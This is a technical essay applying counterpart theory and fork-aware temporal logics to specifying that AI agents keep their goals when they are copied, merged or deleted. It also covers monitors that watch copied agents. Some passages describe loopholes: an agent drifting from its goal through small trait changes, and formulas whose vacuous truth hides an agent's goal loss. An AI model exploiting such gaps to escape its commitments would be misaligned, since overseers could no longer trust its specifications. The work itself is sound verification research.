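We can describe what becomes of b at the fork without deciding whether b is c, d or neither, using a method from the logic of possibility. In *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic*, Lewis (1968) holds that each thing belongs to only one possible world. No other world contains you, but it may contain a *counterpart* of you, someone who resembles you closely in important respects and more closely than anyone else there does. "You might have been a dentist" is true if at least one of your counterparts is a dentist.

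### Translating □ and ◇ into ordinary quantifiers

In this theory □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly". Lewis wanted to replace both with the quantifiers of ordinary logic, so he added predicates for talking about worlds: W(w) for "w is a possible world", I(y, w) for "y is in w" and C(y, x) for "y is a counterpart of x". The translation rule is:

- □φ(x) becomes ∀w∀y((W(w) ∧ I(y, w) ∧ C(y, x)) → φ(y))
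- ◇φ(x) becomes ∃w∃y(W(w) ∧ I(y, w) ∧ C(y, x) ∧ φ(y))

So x is necessarily φ if all its counterparts are φ, and possibly φ if at least one is. Quantifiers inside φ range over only the things in w. If φ contains another □ or ◇, the rule applies again, starting from y. For example, □◇φ(x) means that every counterpart of x has a counterpart that is φ. If φ has two free variables, each gets its own counterpart, and the rule covers every combination.

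Lewis assumes that each thing is its own counterpart and has no other counterpart in its own world. He assumes little else, because being a counterpart depends on similarity. Another world might contain twins who resemble you equally well, both of whom are your counterparts. It might contain a blend of you and your brother, who is a counterpart of you both. If the blend is much more like your brother than like you, you are not its counterpart, although it is yours. In some worlds, nobody is enough like you to be your counterpart.

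The twins have the same structure as a fork, and the blend the same structure as a merge. To get a temporal version, we replace worlds with times and consider only the present and later times. Lewis allows such restrictions, for instance to worlds that obey the laws of nature.

- □φ(x) is true at t when, at t and at every later time, φ is true of every counterpart that x has then.
- ◇φ(x) is true at t when, at t or at some later time, φ is true of at least one counterpart that x has then.

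In the history with one fork and one merge, let an agent's counterparts be the agent itself and any agent that later runs from its state, directly or through other agents. Then □K(a) is false at t0 because a's counterpart d lacks the goal, and ◇K(d) is true at t2 because d's counterpart e has it. Neither result requires a and d, or d and e, to be the same agent.

At t0, □K(a) and the earlier formula □∀x(S(x, a) → K(x)) have the same truth value, but the successor relation is now in the rule for □ instead of the formula. Evaluating K(a) at t2 therefore means checking whether K holds of c and d, which exist then, without having to decide whether K can hold of an agent that no longer exists.

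Agent h does not fit Lewis's picture exactly, because he puts each thing in only one world and h exists at many times. We could give h a new letter at each time. *Counterpart-theoretic Semantics for Quantified Modal Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says we can instead drop Lewis's requirement and let C relate thing-world pairs to one another, without changing the logic. According to the same entry, if C is an equivalence relation and gives everything exactly one counterpart in each world, the semantics is equivalent to the ordinary one with a constant domain. Tracking things by identity is therefore a special case of tracking them by counterparts.

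### Which laws depend on the counterpart relation

Lewis translated several familiar laws and checked what conditions C must meet for them to hold. The table gives the temporal versions.

| Law | What it requires | In the history |
|---|---|---|
| x = y → □(x = y) | nothing has two counterparts at one time | fails at t1, because b has c and d |
| x ≠ y → □(x ≠ y) | no two things share a counterpart | fails at t2, because c and d share e |
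| ∀x□φ(x) → □∀xφ(x) | everything later is a counterpart of something now | fails at t0, because of h |
| ∃x□φ(x) → □∃xφ(x) | everything now has a counterpart at each later time | holds |
| □∀xφ(x) → ∀x□φ(x) | nothing | holds |

The first row allows things to be identical now and distinct later. If m and n both name b at t1, then m = n is true at t1, and so is ◇(m ≠ n), because c and d are both counterparts of b. Unlike Gallois, Lewis does not need to relativize identity to times, because b, c and d are always three distinct things.

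The third row is the Barcan formula. Previously, any new agent refuted it. Now b does not, because whatever is always true of a must be true of b. Only agents with no predecessor, such as h, can make the formula fail. The fifth row is the converse, which no longer depends on whether things disappear. In *BF, CBF and Lewis Semantics*, Corsi argues that the symmetry between the two formulas' conditions on domains is due to Saul Kripke's semantics and not to the meaning of the formulas.

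Universal instantiation now fails even when the name refers to an existing agent, so the restricted rule from free logic fails too. At t1, ∀x◇(x ≠ n) is true. The formula ◇(x ≠ n) holds of h, which is not b, and it holds of b because x and n can be assigned different copies as counterparts. But ◇(n ≠ n) is false because a name gets only one counterpart at a time.

Kripke and Allen Hazen objected that counterpart theory thereby changes the logic of identity and quantification. In *Postscripts to "Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic"*, Lewis (1983) replies that the inference was never a proper instance of the classical rule, because the ◇ hides quantifiers that bind the variables after it. Ordinary logic restricts substitution in the same way. Even if x = y, we cannot replace x with y in ∃y(x ≠ y) to get ∃y(y ≠ y), because the quantifier would capture the new y. Lewis's defence seems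 right, but anyone programming a theorem prover still has to implement the restriction. Fitting's predicate abstraction is one way to mark where substitution is safe.

For past operators, we can let a thing's earlier counterparts be the things it is a counterpart of. Then the principle ◇⁻□φ(x) → φ(x), which failed for d on Gallois's account, holds. If b's counterparts all had the goal from t1 onwards, d would have it at t2.

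### When an agent has no later counterpart

Suppose an operator deletes agent s tonight and nothing runs from its state afterwards. From tomorrow, s has no counterparts, so every statement about all of them is vacuously true. Lewis's □ in effect skips those times. Kripke called this the *weak* reading of necessity, on which "x is necessarily φ" concerns only the worlds where x exists. On the *strong* reading it concerns all worlds. (Wolfgang Schwarz swaps the two labels in some of his notes.)

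The weak reading suits "s will keep its goal", because a promise to keep a goal plausibly applies only for as long as one runs. But it has two odd consequences. First, □∃y(y = s), "s will always exist", comes out true. Second, "r and s will always have the goal" does not imply "r will always have the goal". Suppose r has the goal today and loses it tomorrow, while s has the goal until its deletion and has no counterpart from tomorrow on. Then □(K(r) ∧ K(s)) is true today, because the rule skips the times when s has no counterpart, but □K(r) is false. An operator could therefore hide r's failure by mentioning a deleted agent in the same formula.

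David Kaplan suggested to Lewis that □φ(x) should require every world to contain a counterpart of x that is φ. Nencha (2022), in *On the translation from quantified modal logic to Counterpart Theory*, proposes a strong reading that requires every world to contain a counterpart of x and all of x's counterparts to be φ. If ◇ means "not necessarily not", both proposals make ◇φ(x) true whenever some world contains no counterpart of x. Schwarz, in *Nencha on counterpart semantics*, objects that Plato could then have been a round square merely because he could have failed to exist.

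Schwarz instead lets a term's referent change. When □ moves the evaluation to another time, the term refers to a counterpart at that time, or to nothing if there is none. Simple sentences containing a term that refers to nothing are false, as in negative free logic. The table applies all four proposals to s, where G(x) means "x is reading the password file", which s never does.

| Rule | □K(s) | ◇G(s) | ◇¬∃y(y = s) |
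|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | true | false | false |
| Kaplan | false | true | true |
| Nencha | false | true | true |
| Schwarz | false | false | true |

Only Schwarz's rule gives the natural results in the last two columns: s never reads the file, and s ceases to exist. The "false" in the first column is the familiar drawback of the negative policy, and the earlier remedy, □(E(s) → K(s)), works here too. The strong □ can therefore express the weak promise with an added condition, but Lewis's □ cannot express that s will cease to exist. The strong reading also restores the inference from □(K(r) ∧ K(s)) to □K(r), so it is the better choice for a specification.

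Kracht and Kutz (2001), in *The Semantics of Modal Predicate Logic I. Counterpart-Frames*, study a related system based on positive free logic. They claim that it is complete for a large class of logics, meaning that every formula valid in the semantics has a proof. This would be an advantage over Kripke's semantics with varying domains, which Silvio Ghilardi proved incomplete for every quantified logic from S4.3, the basic logic of □ for times arranged in a line, up to S5. But Schwarz, in *Updated notes on counterpart semantics for modal predicate logic*, reports that Kracht and Kutz's completeness proof is incorrect and that their logic is not complete for their semantics. He found the right logic and a corrected proof, but he could not confirm that counterpart semantics is complete for many of the systems for which Kripke's is incomplete.

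### Copying an agent together with its monitor

Suppose a monitor s watches an agent r, and someone copies the machine that runs them both. Afterwards, s1 watches r1 on the first machine and s2 watches r2 on the second. Intuitively, the monitoring has continued without a gap. But Lewis's rule combines every counterpart of r with every counterpart of s, including r1 with s2, and s2 does not watch r1. So "s will always watch r" is false under this rule.

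Hazen raised this problem in 1979. In Lewis's illustration, the twins Dee and Dum have counterparts on two duplicate planets, a pair of twins on each. If we choose Dee's counterpart from one planet and Dum's from the other, it follows that Dee and Dum could have been unrelated. Lewis's solution is to treat Dee and Dum together as one thing with its own counterparts. The pair of twins on each planet is a counterpart, but a mixed pair need not count as one. In the same way, a specification could treat a monitored agent and its monitor as one system.

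Hazen's own solution changes the semantics to use a set of counterpart relations, each of which gives a thing at most one counterpart at a time. One relation links r to r1 and s to s1, and another links r to r2 and s to s2. The formula □φ is true if φ holds at every later time under each relation in the set. The set leaves out relations that mix the machines, such as one linking r to r1 and s to s2, so "s will always watch r" is true. r still keeps its goal only if both r1 and r2 keep it.

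In *Beyond the Humphrey Objection*, Sider (2006) develops a similar proposal. He starts from an ordinary counterpart relation and deletes just enough links so that nothing has two counterparts in one world and no two things in one world share a counterpart. He calls each result a *thinning*. The drawback is that ◇(m ≠ n) becomes false at t1, because any given thinning assigns the names m and n the same copy of b. At the merge, each thinning links only one of c and d to e. The set of thinnings as a whole still contains the forks and merges, but no formula can refer to both copies of b at once unless its names use different counterpart relations.

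Sider wanted thinnings mainly for "actually", which moves the evaluation to a single world, and he notes that "in n minutes" has the same problem. At t1, "b will have the goal in one step" and "b will lack the goal in one step" are both false if every counterpart must satisfy the predicate, and both true if one counterpart is enough. Under a single thinning, exactly one of the two sentences is true, and the choice of thinning determines which.

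### Direct comparison or a chain of steps

Similarity can also decrease over successive updates. Suppose an agent has ten traits, each update changes a trait that no earlier update has changed, and two versions are counterparts if they share at least eight traits.

| Version | Traits shared with the version before | Traits shared with v0 |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | – | 10 |
| v1 | 9 | 9 |
| v2 | 9 | 8 |
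| v3 | 9 | 7 |

Each version is a counterpart of the one before it, but v3 is not a counterpart of v0 if we compare them directly. If we accept chains of counterparts instead, v3 counts, and so does v10, which shares no traits with v0. The choice between direct comparison and chains resembles Parfit's distinction between connectedness and continuity.

Lewis preferred direct comparison for possible worlds because something that closely resembles your counterpart may not closely resemble you. Many philosophers share this intuition. In Roderick Chisholm's paradox, a series of small changes, each of which seems possible, turns a thing into something it could not have been. A common response is to deny that whatever is possibly possible is possible. Ramachandran (2020) argues in *Chisholm's Modal Paradox(es) and Counterpart Theory* that this denial alone does not resolve the paradox and that a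 satisfactory solution requires counterparts.

In temporal logic, direct comparison means that □φ → □□φ can fail even when the order of times is transitive. Suppose v0, v1 and v2 have the goal and v3 does not. At t0, □K(v0) is true under Lewis's rule, because v3 is not among v0's counterparts. But □□K(v0) is false, because v3 is a counterpart of v2. Lewis gives the exact condition for the principle to hold, which is that if y is a counterpart of x at a later time, and z is a counterpart of y at a time later still, then z is a counterpart of x.

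The induction principle φ ∧ □(φ → ○φ) → □φ can also fail. Suppose that the fourth update restores the first trait, so that v4 again shares eight traits with v0, and that v4 then runs unchanged forever. Let v0 to v3 have the goal and v4 lack it. Then K(v0) is true at t0. The formula □(K(v0) → ○K(v0)) is also true, because it covers the steps from v0, v1 and v2, which all preserve the goal, but not the step from v3 to v4, since v3 is not a counterpart of v0. Yet □K(v0) is false, because v4 is a counterpart of v0 and lacks the goal.

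| Law | Direct comparison | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| □φ → φ | holds | holds |
| □φ → □□φ | can fail | holds |
| φ ∧ □(φ → ○φ) → □φ | can fail | holds |

With chains, every counterpart at the next time comes from a counterpart one step earlier, so induction covers every version. For formulas without names or free variables, such as ∀xK(x), all three laws hold with or without chains.

Chains are the better choice for a promise about successors. With direct comparison, an agent that wanted to drop its goal could escape its promise by first changing three unrelated traits. With chains, K always refers to the first agent's goal, so any drift away from that goal still breaks the promise, however small the steps. This makes the usual objection to chains, that they let a thing drift into something unrecognizable, weaker here. Direct comparison suits other purposes, such as deciding whether a safety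 certificate for v0 still applies to v3.

A disadvantage of chains is that they depend on how finely the model divides time. If a log records only every third version, v0 and v3 become neighbours, and the chain breaks because they share only seven traits. A model should therefore have one step for each update, or take the links from a record of the updates.

### Stages and counting over an interval

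Sider distinguishes two views of what is K at t0 if a has counterparts at other times. Both assume that things have temporal parts. On the *worm view*, a name refers to a whole that stretches through time, as in Lewis's theory of overlapping persons. On the *stage view*, it refers to the present stage, which will be K if it has a later counterpart that is K.

The stage view gives the ordinary number when we count things at the present moment. If a person is going to divide tomorrow, there is only one person stage in the room today, so we count one person without Lewis's special method of counting. The stage view also lets us say that a clay statue is identical with the lump today, even if somebody is going to squash it tomorrow and only the lump will survive. This is consistent because "the statue" is associated with one counterpart relation and "the lump" with another.

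One complication is that some properties of a stage depend on other stages. Sider's example is being a dog, which depends partly on what the animal was like earlier. Having a goal may be similar, since a single step of a program might not be enough to show the program's goal.

Counting across times is harder for the stage view. If time is continuous, there are infinitely many person stages, so counting stages gives the wrong answer to "How many people will there ever be?" Sider at first replied that we count worms in such cases. Sarah Moss then found a case in which neither count is right. Suppose Sider will divide in a year. How many people have been sitting at his desk during the last hour? The natural answer is one, but two worms and infinitely many stages have been sitting there.

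In response, Sider lets the period under discussion determine what we count. We count the distinct segments of worms that fall within that period. Both worms in Sider's example have the same segment in the last hour, so we count one. We count stages if the period is the present moment, and whole worms if it is all of time.

This also answers the question of how to count copies that merge, which was left open earlier. From t0 to t1, the overlapping agents p and q have the same segment, a–b, so with h there are two agents. From t2 to t3 there are three, because c–e and d–e are different segments even though they share an end. Under a limit of ten agents a year, copies made and merged within the year would then count separately, but an agent that forked the following year would count only once.

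### The Humphrey objection

Kripke objected that Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 American presidential election, cares very much that he might have won, but "could not care less" whether someone else, however similar, wins in another possible world. The temporal version of this objection is that when a says "I will keep my goal", it is talking about itself, not about a later agent e.

Lewis and Sider both answer that Humphrey himself has the property of possibly winning. He has it because one of his counterparts wins, just as someone is an uncle because of facts about a niece or nephew. Lewis thinks that "himself" in "he himself might have won" applies to the whole phrase "might have won", so counterpart theory makes the sentence true of Humphrey.

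The objector can reply that Humphrey's attitudes still differ, because he cares about possibly winning and is indifferent to having a counterpart who wins. Sider says that one can care about a property under one description and not under another, as long as it isn't obvious that both descriptions fit the same property. Sider's answer shows that the objection does not refute the theory, but it gives no reason to accept the theory. He relies instead on the theory's usefulness, including its flexibility about forks.

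Lewis also considers treating Humphrey as a larger object with a part in each of many worlds. The part that regrets the defeat would still not be the part that wins, and the counterpart relation would still connect them, so he sees no gain in adding the larger object. The same argument applies to time if an agent is a worm, since the stage that makes the promise is not the stage that keeps it.

The objection is most serious for an agent's own motives. If a does not care about e the way it cares about itself, it may have little reason to ensure that e has the goal. For the operator, as on Parfit's view, it makes no difference whether e is identical to a.

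### Several counterpart relations without stages

Schwarz's *Counterpart theory and the paradox of occasional identity* (2014) separates the semantics from the claim that names refer to stages. He writes that Humphrey's counterpart at other times or worlds "is none other than Humphrey himself". How we interpret a name changes from one time to another. An operator such as "at t2" can change what a name inside it refers to, so two names for one thing at t1 may refer to different things at t2. In a blog post, Schwarz says that if he splits into two people tonight, he will "doubly exist" tomorrow, as a river with two branches may doubly exist at a border. In the same sense, b doubly exists at t2, once as c and once as d.

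Lewis's original language contained only □ and ◇, so it had no sentences about a definite time. Schwarz's semantics includes such sentences and also allows names for things that do not exist now, so it covers a log entry at t3 about what a was doing at t0.

There can also be several counterpart relations, depending on the kind of thing. Lewis had recognized by 1971 that a person and a body may need different ones, but he did not know how to build this into a formal semantics, because it was unclear what determines the relation for each term. In a software example, suppose "the process" and "the program" both refer to a at t0, and an update at t1 restarts the process. The process relation then links a to nothing at t1, while the program relation links it to b. "The process will stop and the program will continue" is therefore true, although the process and the program are one thing at t0.

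Schwarz's main claim in *Two papers on counterpart semantics* is that the advantages of the semantics do not require the metaphysics of counterpart theory. An engineer can therefore keep her existing agents and process identifiers and add a counterpart relation between them for each kind of thing she needs to track.

She has to fix those relations before anyone evaluates the promise. Lewis warns that similarity is so vague and context-sensitive that "it is hard to say anything false about essences". At one extreme, everything is a counterpart of everything, and □K(a) requires every agent that runs from t0 on to have the goal. At the other, a thing's only counterpart is itself, so on the weak reading a keeps its promise merely by having the goal at t0, whatever b and its copies do.

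## Stating goal preservation when agents fork and merge

In a specification, the successor relation can be built into the model, so that it is fixed before anyone evaluates the promise. Gadducci and colleagues designed a logic that works this way for networks whose nodes split, merge and vanish, and agents can take the place of the nodes.

### Giving each state its own agents

In this logic each state has its own set of elements, and a label has a meaning only within one state. Each transition from one state to the next comes with a relation that links elements of the first to elements of the second. If the relation links b to c, then c is a successor of b. The links represent four kinds of event:

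- creation: an element has no predecessor, like h at t1;
- deletion: an element has no successor;
- duplication: an element has two or more successors, like b;
- merging: two elements share a successor, like c and d.

A *trace* is an infinite sequence of transitions, each starting in the state where the previous one ended. Every formula is true or false relative to a trace. The logic chains successor links across steps, so e is a successor of b because c is a successor of b and e is a successor of c. Such chains suit a promise about successors better than direct comparison does.

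In a network, if one connection is a successor of another, its ends must also be successors of the other's ends. This helps when a monitor s watches an agent r and someone copies the machine that runs them both. We can treat "s watches r" as a connection, which is an element in its own right. After the copying, it has two successors, one on each machine. A formula about the two ends of a connection then never pairs the monitor on one machine with the agent on the other.

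Gadducci and colleagues reject the more common approach, in which every state draws its elements from one universal set. An element of that set is the same individual wherever it appears, so a transition can keep or drop an element but cannot split one into two or merge two into one. An element that disappears and later reappears must also be the same individual as before.

This objection succeeds if things at different times can be connected only by being the same element. It doesn't rule out a constant domain with a separate predicate S for succession, as in □∀x(S(x, a) → K(x)). The new logic's advantage over that approach is convenience, because its temporal operators follow the succession links and the formula doesn't have to mention them.

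### Two versions of each operator

When an agent has several successors, "at the next time, b is K" can mean either that at least one of them is K or that all of them are. The logic has operators for both readings. In this section, the hollow symbols ○, □ and ◇ stand for the some-successor versions, and the filled symbols ●, ■ and ◆ for the all-successors versions. At the present moment, an agent's only successor is itself.

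| Formula | True at time t when |
|---|---|
| ○K(x) | at the next time, at least one successor of x is K |
| ●K(x) | at the next time, every successor of x is K |
| □K(x) | at t and at every later time, at least one successor that x has then is K |
| ■K(x) | at t and at every later time, every successor that x has then is K |
| ◇K(x) | at t or at some later time, at least one successor that x has then is K |
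| ◆K(x) | at t or at some later time, every successor that x has then is K |

Gadducci and colleagues call ● "next-forall" and write it as A. They define □ and ◇ from operators for "until", and ■ and ◆ from the all-successors versions of those operators. Lewis's rule for □, which covered every counterpart, corresponds to ■.

As under Lewis's rule, each name or free variable in a formula gets its own successor. If a formula has no names or free variables, as in □∃xK(x), there is no agent to follow, so the hollow and filled versions have the same truth value.

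We also need the filled operators to express negation. To deny that some successor will be K is to claim that every successor will fail to be K, so ¬○K(x) is equivalent to ●¬K(x). Similarly, ¬◇K(x) is equivalent to ■¬K(x), and ¬□K(x) is equivalent to ◆¬K(x). In ordinary temporal logic, "always K" is false if K fails at some time, but □K(x) is false only if there is a time at which every successor lacks the goal.

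### Evaluating the history with one fork and one merge

The links in the history run from a to b, from b to c and d, and from c and d to e. From then on e is its own successor, and h is its own successor from t1 on. No link runs from a to h.

| Time | Formula | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | □K(a) | true | a, b, c and e are K in turn |
| t0 | ■K(a) | false | d lacks the goal at t2 |
| t0 | ◇¬K(a) | true | d lacks the goal at t2 |
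| t1 | ○K(b) | true | c is K |
| t1 | ○¬K(b) | true | d is not K |
| t1 | ●K(b) | false | d is not K |
| t2 | c ≠ d ∧ ◇(c = d) | true | both have e as their successor at t3 |

The first three rows show that □K(a), which reads "a always keeps the goal" in the some-successor sense, can be true even though a will also have a successor without the goal. An alarm triggered when □K(a) is false would therefore not sound while d runs, but one triggered when ■K(a) is false would.

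At t1, "b will next keep the goal" and "b will next lack it" are both true. As with Moyer's branching persons, the two statements do not contradict each other, because ○(K(b) ∧ ¬K(b)) is false. But this logic gives that result without requiring any particular view of what b is.

The last row uses a formula that Gadducci and colleagues call *willMerge*. As in Lewis's theory, the formula is consistent because the identity sign inside ◇ compares successors.

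### Different transitions between the same two states

Suppose a server runs two agents, r and s, and restarts with a single agent u. The operator may have started u from r's saved state or from s's. The server ends up in the same state either way, but u is a successor of r in the first case and of s in the second. An ordinary accessibility relation does not distinguish the two cases, because it records only that one server state can follow another.

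*A Presheaf Semantics for Quantified Temporal Logics* (Gadducci and Trotta, 2021) uses category theory to distinguish different ways of getting from one state to another. The states are the objects of a category, and the ways of getting between them are its arrows. Two arrows can run between the same pair of states. A *relational presheaf* assigns to each state a set of elements and to each arrow a relation between the elements of its two states. Following one arrow and then another must link the same elements as following the combined arrow.

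In the running example, a network's connections represent processes and its nodes channels. One state contains two processes, and two transitions lead from it to the same one-process state, each discarding a different process. In this version, the definition of "next" requires a process to have a suitable successor on *every* possible transition, so neither process counts as surviving the next step.

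The 2023 logic also allows several transitions between two states, but a formula is evaluated along one chosen trace. If u has the goal, then "r will next have the goal" is true on the trace where u is r's successor and false on the other. The same formula is false in the 2021 version, because r has no successor on one of the transitions. Someone who must approve a system before knowing which transition it will take has to use the 2021 version or check every trace.

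### When the goal survives but no line keeps it

A weakness of □K(b) appears in a slightly different history, in which b forks into c and d, c becomes c′, and d becomes d′.

| Time | Agents that exist | K holds of | K fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | b | b | – |
| t2 | c, d | c | d |
| t3 and ever after | c′, d′ | d′ | c′ |

At t1, □K(b) is true because b is K at t1, its successor c is K at t2, and its successor d′ is K from t3 onwards. But neither of the two lines of succession keeps the goal throughout. The line b, c, c′ loses it at t3, and the line b, d, d′ lacks it at t2. So d′ cannot have inherited the goal from d. It may have copied the goal from c, or somebody may have installed it.

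In ordinary temporal logic, "always φ" means the same as "φ now, and at the next time always φ":

□φ ↔ φ ∧ ○□φ

This is the *expansion law* for □. To test it on the new history, let φ be K(b). The left side is true at t1. The right side is true only if b has a successor at t2 for which □K is true. But □K is false for c, because c′ lacks the goal, and false for d, because d itself lacks it, so the right side is false.

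The law fails because □ lets us choose a different successor for each time, while the right side requires us to choose c or d at t2 and then follow only that agent's descendants. The implication from φ ∧ ○□φ to □φ is still valid, because any descendant of c or d is also a descendant of b. So a step-by-step proof of □K(b) is reliable, but □K(b) can be true even when no such proof exists.

Gadducci and colleagues prove the failure with an example that uses "until". An element forks, and two steps later one of its successors has the property R. At each earlier step, some successor has the property B. "B until R" is therefore true of the original element but false of both copies.

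The expansion laws ◇φ ↔ φ ∨ ○◇φ and ■φ ↔ φ ∧ ●■φ are still valid. The operator ◇ requires φ to hold for some successor at some time, and ■ requires it to hold for every successor at every time. The expansion laws fail for □, which combines "every time" with "some successor", and for ◆, which combines "some time" with "every successor". In the new history, each of b's copies lacks the goal at t2 or from t3 onwards, so ●◆¬K(b) is true at t1. But b's successors never all lack the goal at the same time, so ◆¬K(b) is false.

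The failure affects proof tools that replace □ by its step-by-step meaning. *Monodic Temporal Resolution*, by Degtyarev, Fisher and Konev, describes such a method for ordinary temporal logic. The method replaces □φ(x) by a new predicate R(x) and adds two conditions: whatever is R is φ, and whatever is R is R at the next time (○R). This is correct if x remains the same thing. If x can fork and ○ means "some successor", the two conditions require one unbroken line of successors that are all φ. b cannot satisfy both conditions, although □K(b) is true. With ● in place of ○, the conditions express ■K(b).

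Gadducci and Trotta had earlier described "until" and its weaker variant by fixed points, which amounts to assuming the expansion laws. The 2023 paper restricts that description to models without forks. For □K(b), the fixed-point description gives the largest set of agents in which every member is K and has a successor in the set. An agent belongs to this set exactly when an unbroken line of K agents starts from it. The description is therefore worth keeping as a third reading of the promise, stronger than □K(b) and weaker than a guarantee about every line.

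#### Induction when agents fork

The induction principle φ ∧ □(φ → ○φ) → □φ does not support the informal argument for goal preservation on the some-successor reading. Change the history once more so that d′ lacks the goal too, which leaves only b and c with it. Then K(b) is true at t1, and □(K(b) → ○K(b)) is also true:

- at t1, b is K and has a successor that is K;
- at t2, d is not K, so "if it is K, it has a K successor" is trivially true of d;
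- from t3 onwards, the same is trivially true of c′ and d′.

Yet □K(b) is false, because nobody has the goal at t3. A successor without the goal satisfies the step condition vacuously, and the □ in front of the condition requires only one successor at each time to satisfy it.

We can repair the argument by replacing the step condition with either of two conditions. The first, □∀x(K(x) → ○K(x)), applies to every existing agent, so it fails because of c at t2. Together with K(b), it implies that an unbroken line keeps the goal. The second, □∀x(K(x) → ●K(x)), implies ■K(b) when combined with K(b). Both conditions also apply to agents unrelated to b, so they may be stronger than what b promised.

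### When an agent has no successor

Like Lewis's □, the all-successors operators are vacuously satisfied when an agent has no successor. If someone shuts b down after t1 and nothing runs from its state, ●K(b) and ●¬K(b) are both true at t1. Since b itself had the goal, ■K(b) is true as well. In an example by Gadducci and colleagues, a connection in a network has no successor at the next step, so "every successor is a loop" is true of it.

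To repair this, we can require at least one successor and also require every successor to comply. For one step the formula is

○K(b) ∧ ●K(b)

and for all later times it is

□K(b) ∧ ■K(b)

The first half of the formula rules out a shutdown of the whole family, and the second half rules out successors without the goal. If b makes ten copies and nine are shut down, the formula can still be true, because it requires only one branch to continue.

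The repaired formula also excludes the history with c′ and d′, in which ■K(b) is false. If b has only finitely many successors at each time, the formula guarantees an unbroken line as well. In that case, the family can have members at every time only if at least one line continues forever, and by ■K(b) everyone in that line has the goal.

Whether to add the first half depends on what the promise is for. If an operator wants to be sure that some agent will carry on the work, the repaired formula is right. If she only wants to be sure that nothing descended from b pursues a different goal, ■K(b) is enough. With the first half added, switching off b and all its descendants would break the promise.

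### How an unused variable can change the truth value

In this logic, adding ∀x or ∃x to a formula that does not contain x can change its truth value, because the clauses for the temporal operators follow every variable that has a value, including those not in the formula. In classical logic, adding such a quantifier makes no difference as long as something exists.

In an example from Gadducci and colleagues, each state has a single element, which vanishes at the next step and is replaced by a new, unrelated one. The formula ○true means only that there is a next state, so it is true. But ∃x○true is false, because the quantifier assigns the current element to x, and ○ then requires that element to have a successor, which it does not.

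The same thing can happen on a server that replaces its agent every night with one that has the same goal but inherits nothing. □∃yK(y), "some agent will always have the goal", is true. Someone who writes ∀x□∃yK(y), perhaps by leaving in a variable from an earlier draft, gets a false formula, because tonight's agent has no successor tomorrow. With ■ the error is more dangerous because it can hide the loss of the goal. If tomorrow's agent and all later ones lack the goal, □∃yK(y) is false, as it should be, but ∀x■∃yK(y) is true today, because x has no successors from tomorrow on and the formula then requires nothing.

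Gadducci and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to follow only the variables that occur free in the formula after the operator. They kept the other rule because it was easier to present and suited their implementation. The remedy seems worth the extra work for specifications, since people often edit formulas and leave unused quantifiers behind.

### Which laws return when the links are simpler

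Some of these failures disappear if no agent ever has more than one successor, while others disappear only if every agent has exactly one. Merges do not reintroduce the failures in either case.

| Law | Forks allowed | At most one successor | Exactly one successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇φ ↔ φ ∨ ○◇φ | holds | holds | holds |
| ■φ ↔ φ ∧ ●■φ | holds | holds | holds |
| □φ ↔ φ ∧ ○□φ | can fail | holds | holds |
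| ◆φ ↔ φ ∨ ●◆φ | can fail | holds | holds |
| (○φ ∧ ○ψ) → ○(φ ∧ ψ) | can fail | holds | holds |
| ●φ → ○φ | can fail | can fail | holds |
| □φ ↔ ¬◇¬φ | can fail | can fail | holds |

If forks are impossible, each agent has at most one line of successors, so choosing a new successor for each time gives no extra freedom. All the expansion laws, including those for "until", then hold again, as does the fixed-point description. Agents can still lack successors, though, and the last two laws fail for a deleted agent because □K and ◇¬K are both false when it has no successor.

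If each agent has exactly one successor, the hollow and filled versions are equivalent and the logic reduces to ordinary temporal logic. Few systems that copy and delete agents meet this condition. Sider's thinnings rule out forks, so the laws in the middle column hold within each thinning.

### What a machine can check

A short program could evaluate every formula in this section on both histories, because nothing changes in either after t3. For agents that nobody has built, we need to know whether a formula is true in *all* models that fit a specification. This is much harder to find out, and for full first-order temporal logic no algorithm can decide it.

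One response is to have people write the proofs and a machine check them. Gadducci and colleagues formalized their models, the rules for evaluating formulas and the conversion of negations in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant. A user describes the kinds of elements, the states and the links between them, and Agda checks that the links respect the structure of each state. The user then writes a formula and a proof that it is true in the model. Agda has also checked the proofs that the expansion laws hold again when forks are excluded.

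Agda uses constructive logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Reasoning with negation is awkward in this logic, so the formalization moves negations inwards until they apply only to the simplest formulas. For example, ¬○K(b) becomes ●¬K(b). The filled operators make this conversion possible. The proof that it preserves each formula's meaning relies on classical principles added as assumptions. Agda reliably checks proofs but gives little help in finding them. Its search tool handles some simple cases, but Gadducci and colleagues say it is nowhere near as capable as specialized model checkers.

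#### Fragments that a machine can decide

A fully automatic answer is possible for restricted languages. Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2000), in *Decidable fragment of first-order temporal logics*, introduced the monodic fragment, which allows at most one free variable under a temporal operator. They reduced the question of whether a monodic formula has a model to a question about classical logic without time. If the classical part of the language is decidable, the temporal version usually is too. According to Artale, Hampson and colleagues (2025), in *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions*, this works, for example, for formulas that use only two variables and for *guarded* formulas, where, roughly, a simple formula restricts each quantifier, as S(x, a) does in ∀x(S(x, a) → K(x)).

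These results are about ordinary models, in which each variable keeps its value and the domain is constant or grows. They do not cover the logic with forks directly, but a specification can describe forks with predicates over a constant domain. Let P(y, x) mean that x has just continued from y, where an agent that simply keeps running continues from itself. Let D(x) mean "x descends from a", and let W(x) mean "x descended from a one step ago". In the following conditions □ and ○ have their ordinary meaning:

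- at t0, ∀x(D(x) ↔ E(x)), because a is the only agent that exists then;
- □∀x(D(x) → ○W(x)) and □∀x(¬D(x) → ○¬W(x)), so that W remembers D for one step;
- ○□∀x(D(x) ↔ ∃y(P(y, x) ∧ W(y))), so that from t1 onwards an agent descends from a exactly when it has continued from an agent that did.

No temporal operator here has more than one free variable in its scope, and two variables are enough for all the conditions. The different readings of the promise become ordinary formulas:

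| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| □K(a): at each time some successor is K | □∃x(D(x) ∧ K(x)) |
| ■K(a): at each time every successor is K | □∀x(D(x) → K(x)) |
| The repaired promise | both of the above |

We can also express the reading with an unbroken line by adding "x is K" to the first and third conditions, so that D marks only agents that end an unbroken line of K agents, and then requiring □∃xD(x). In the history with c′ and d′, starting from b, D marks b and c but nobody at t3, so the formula is false. The formula captures lines that continue forever, provided only finitely many agents exist at each time.

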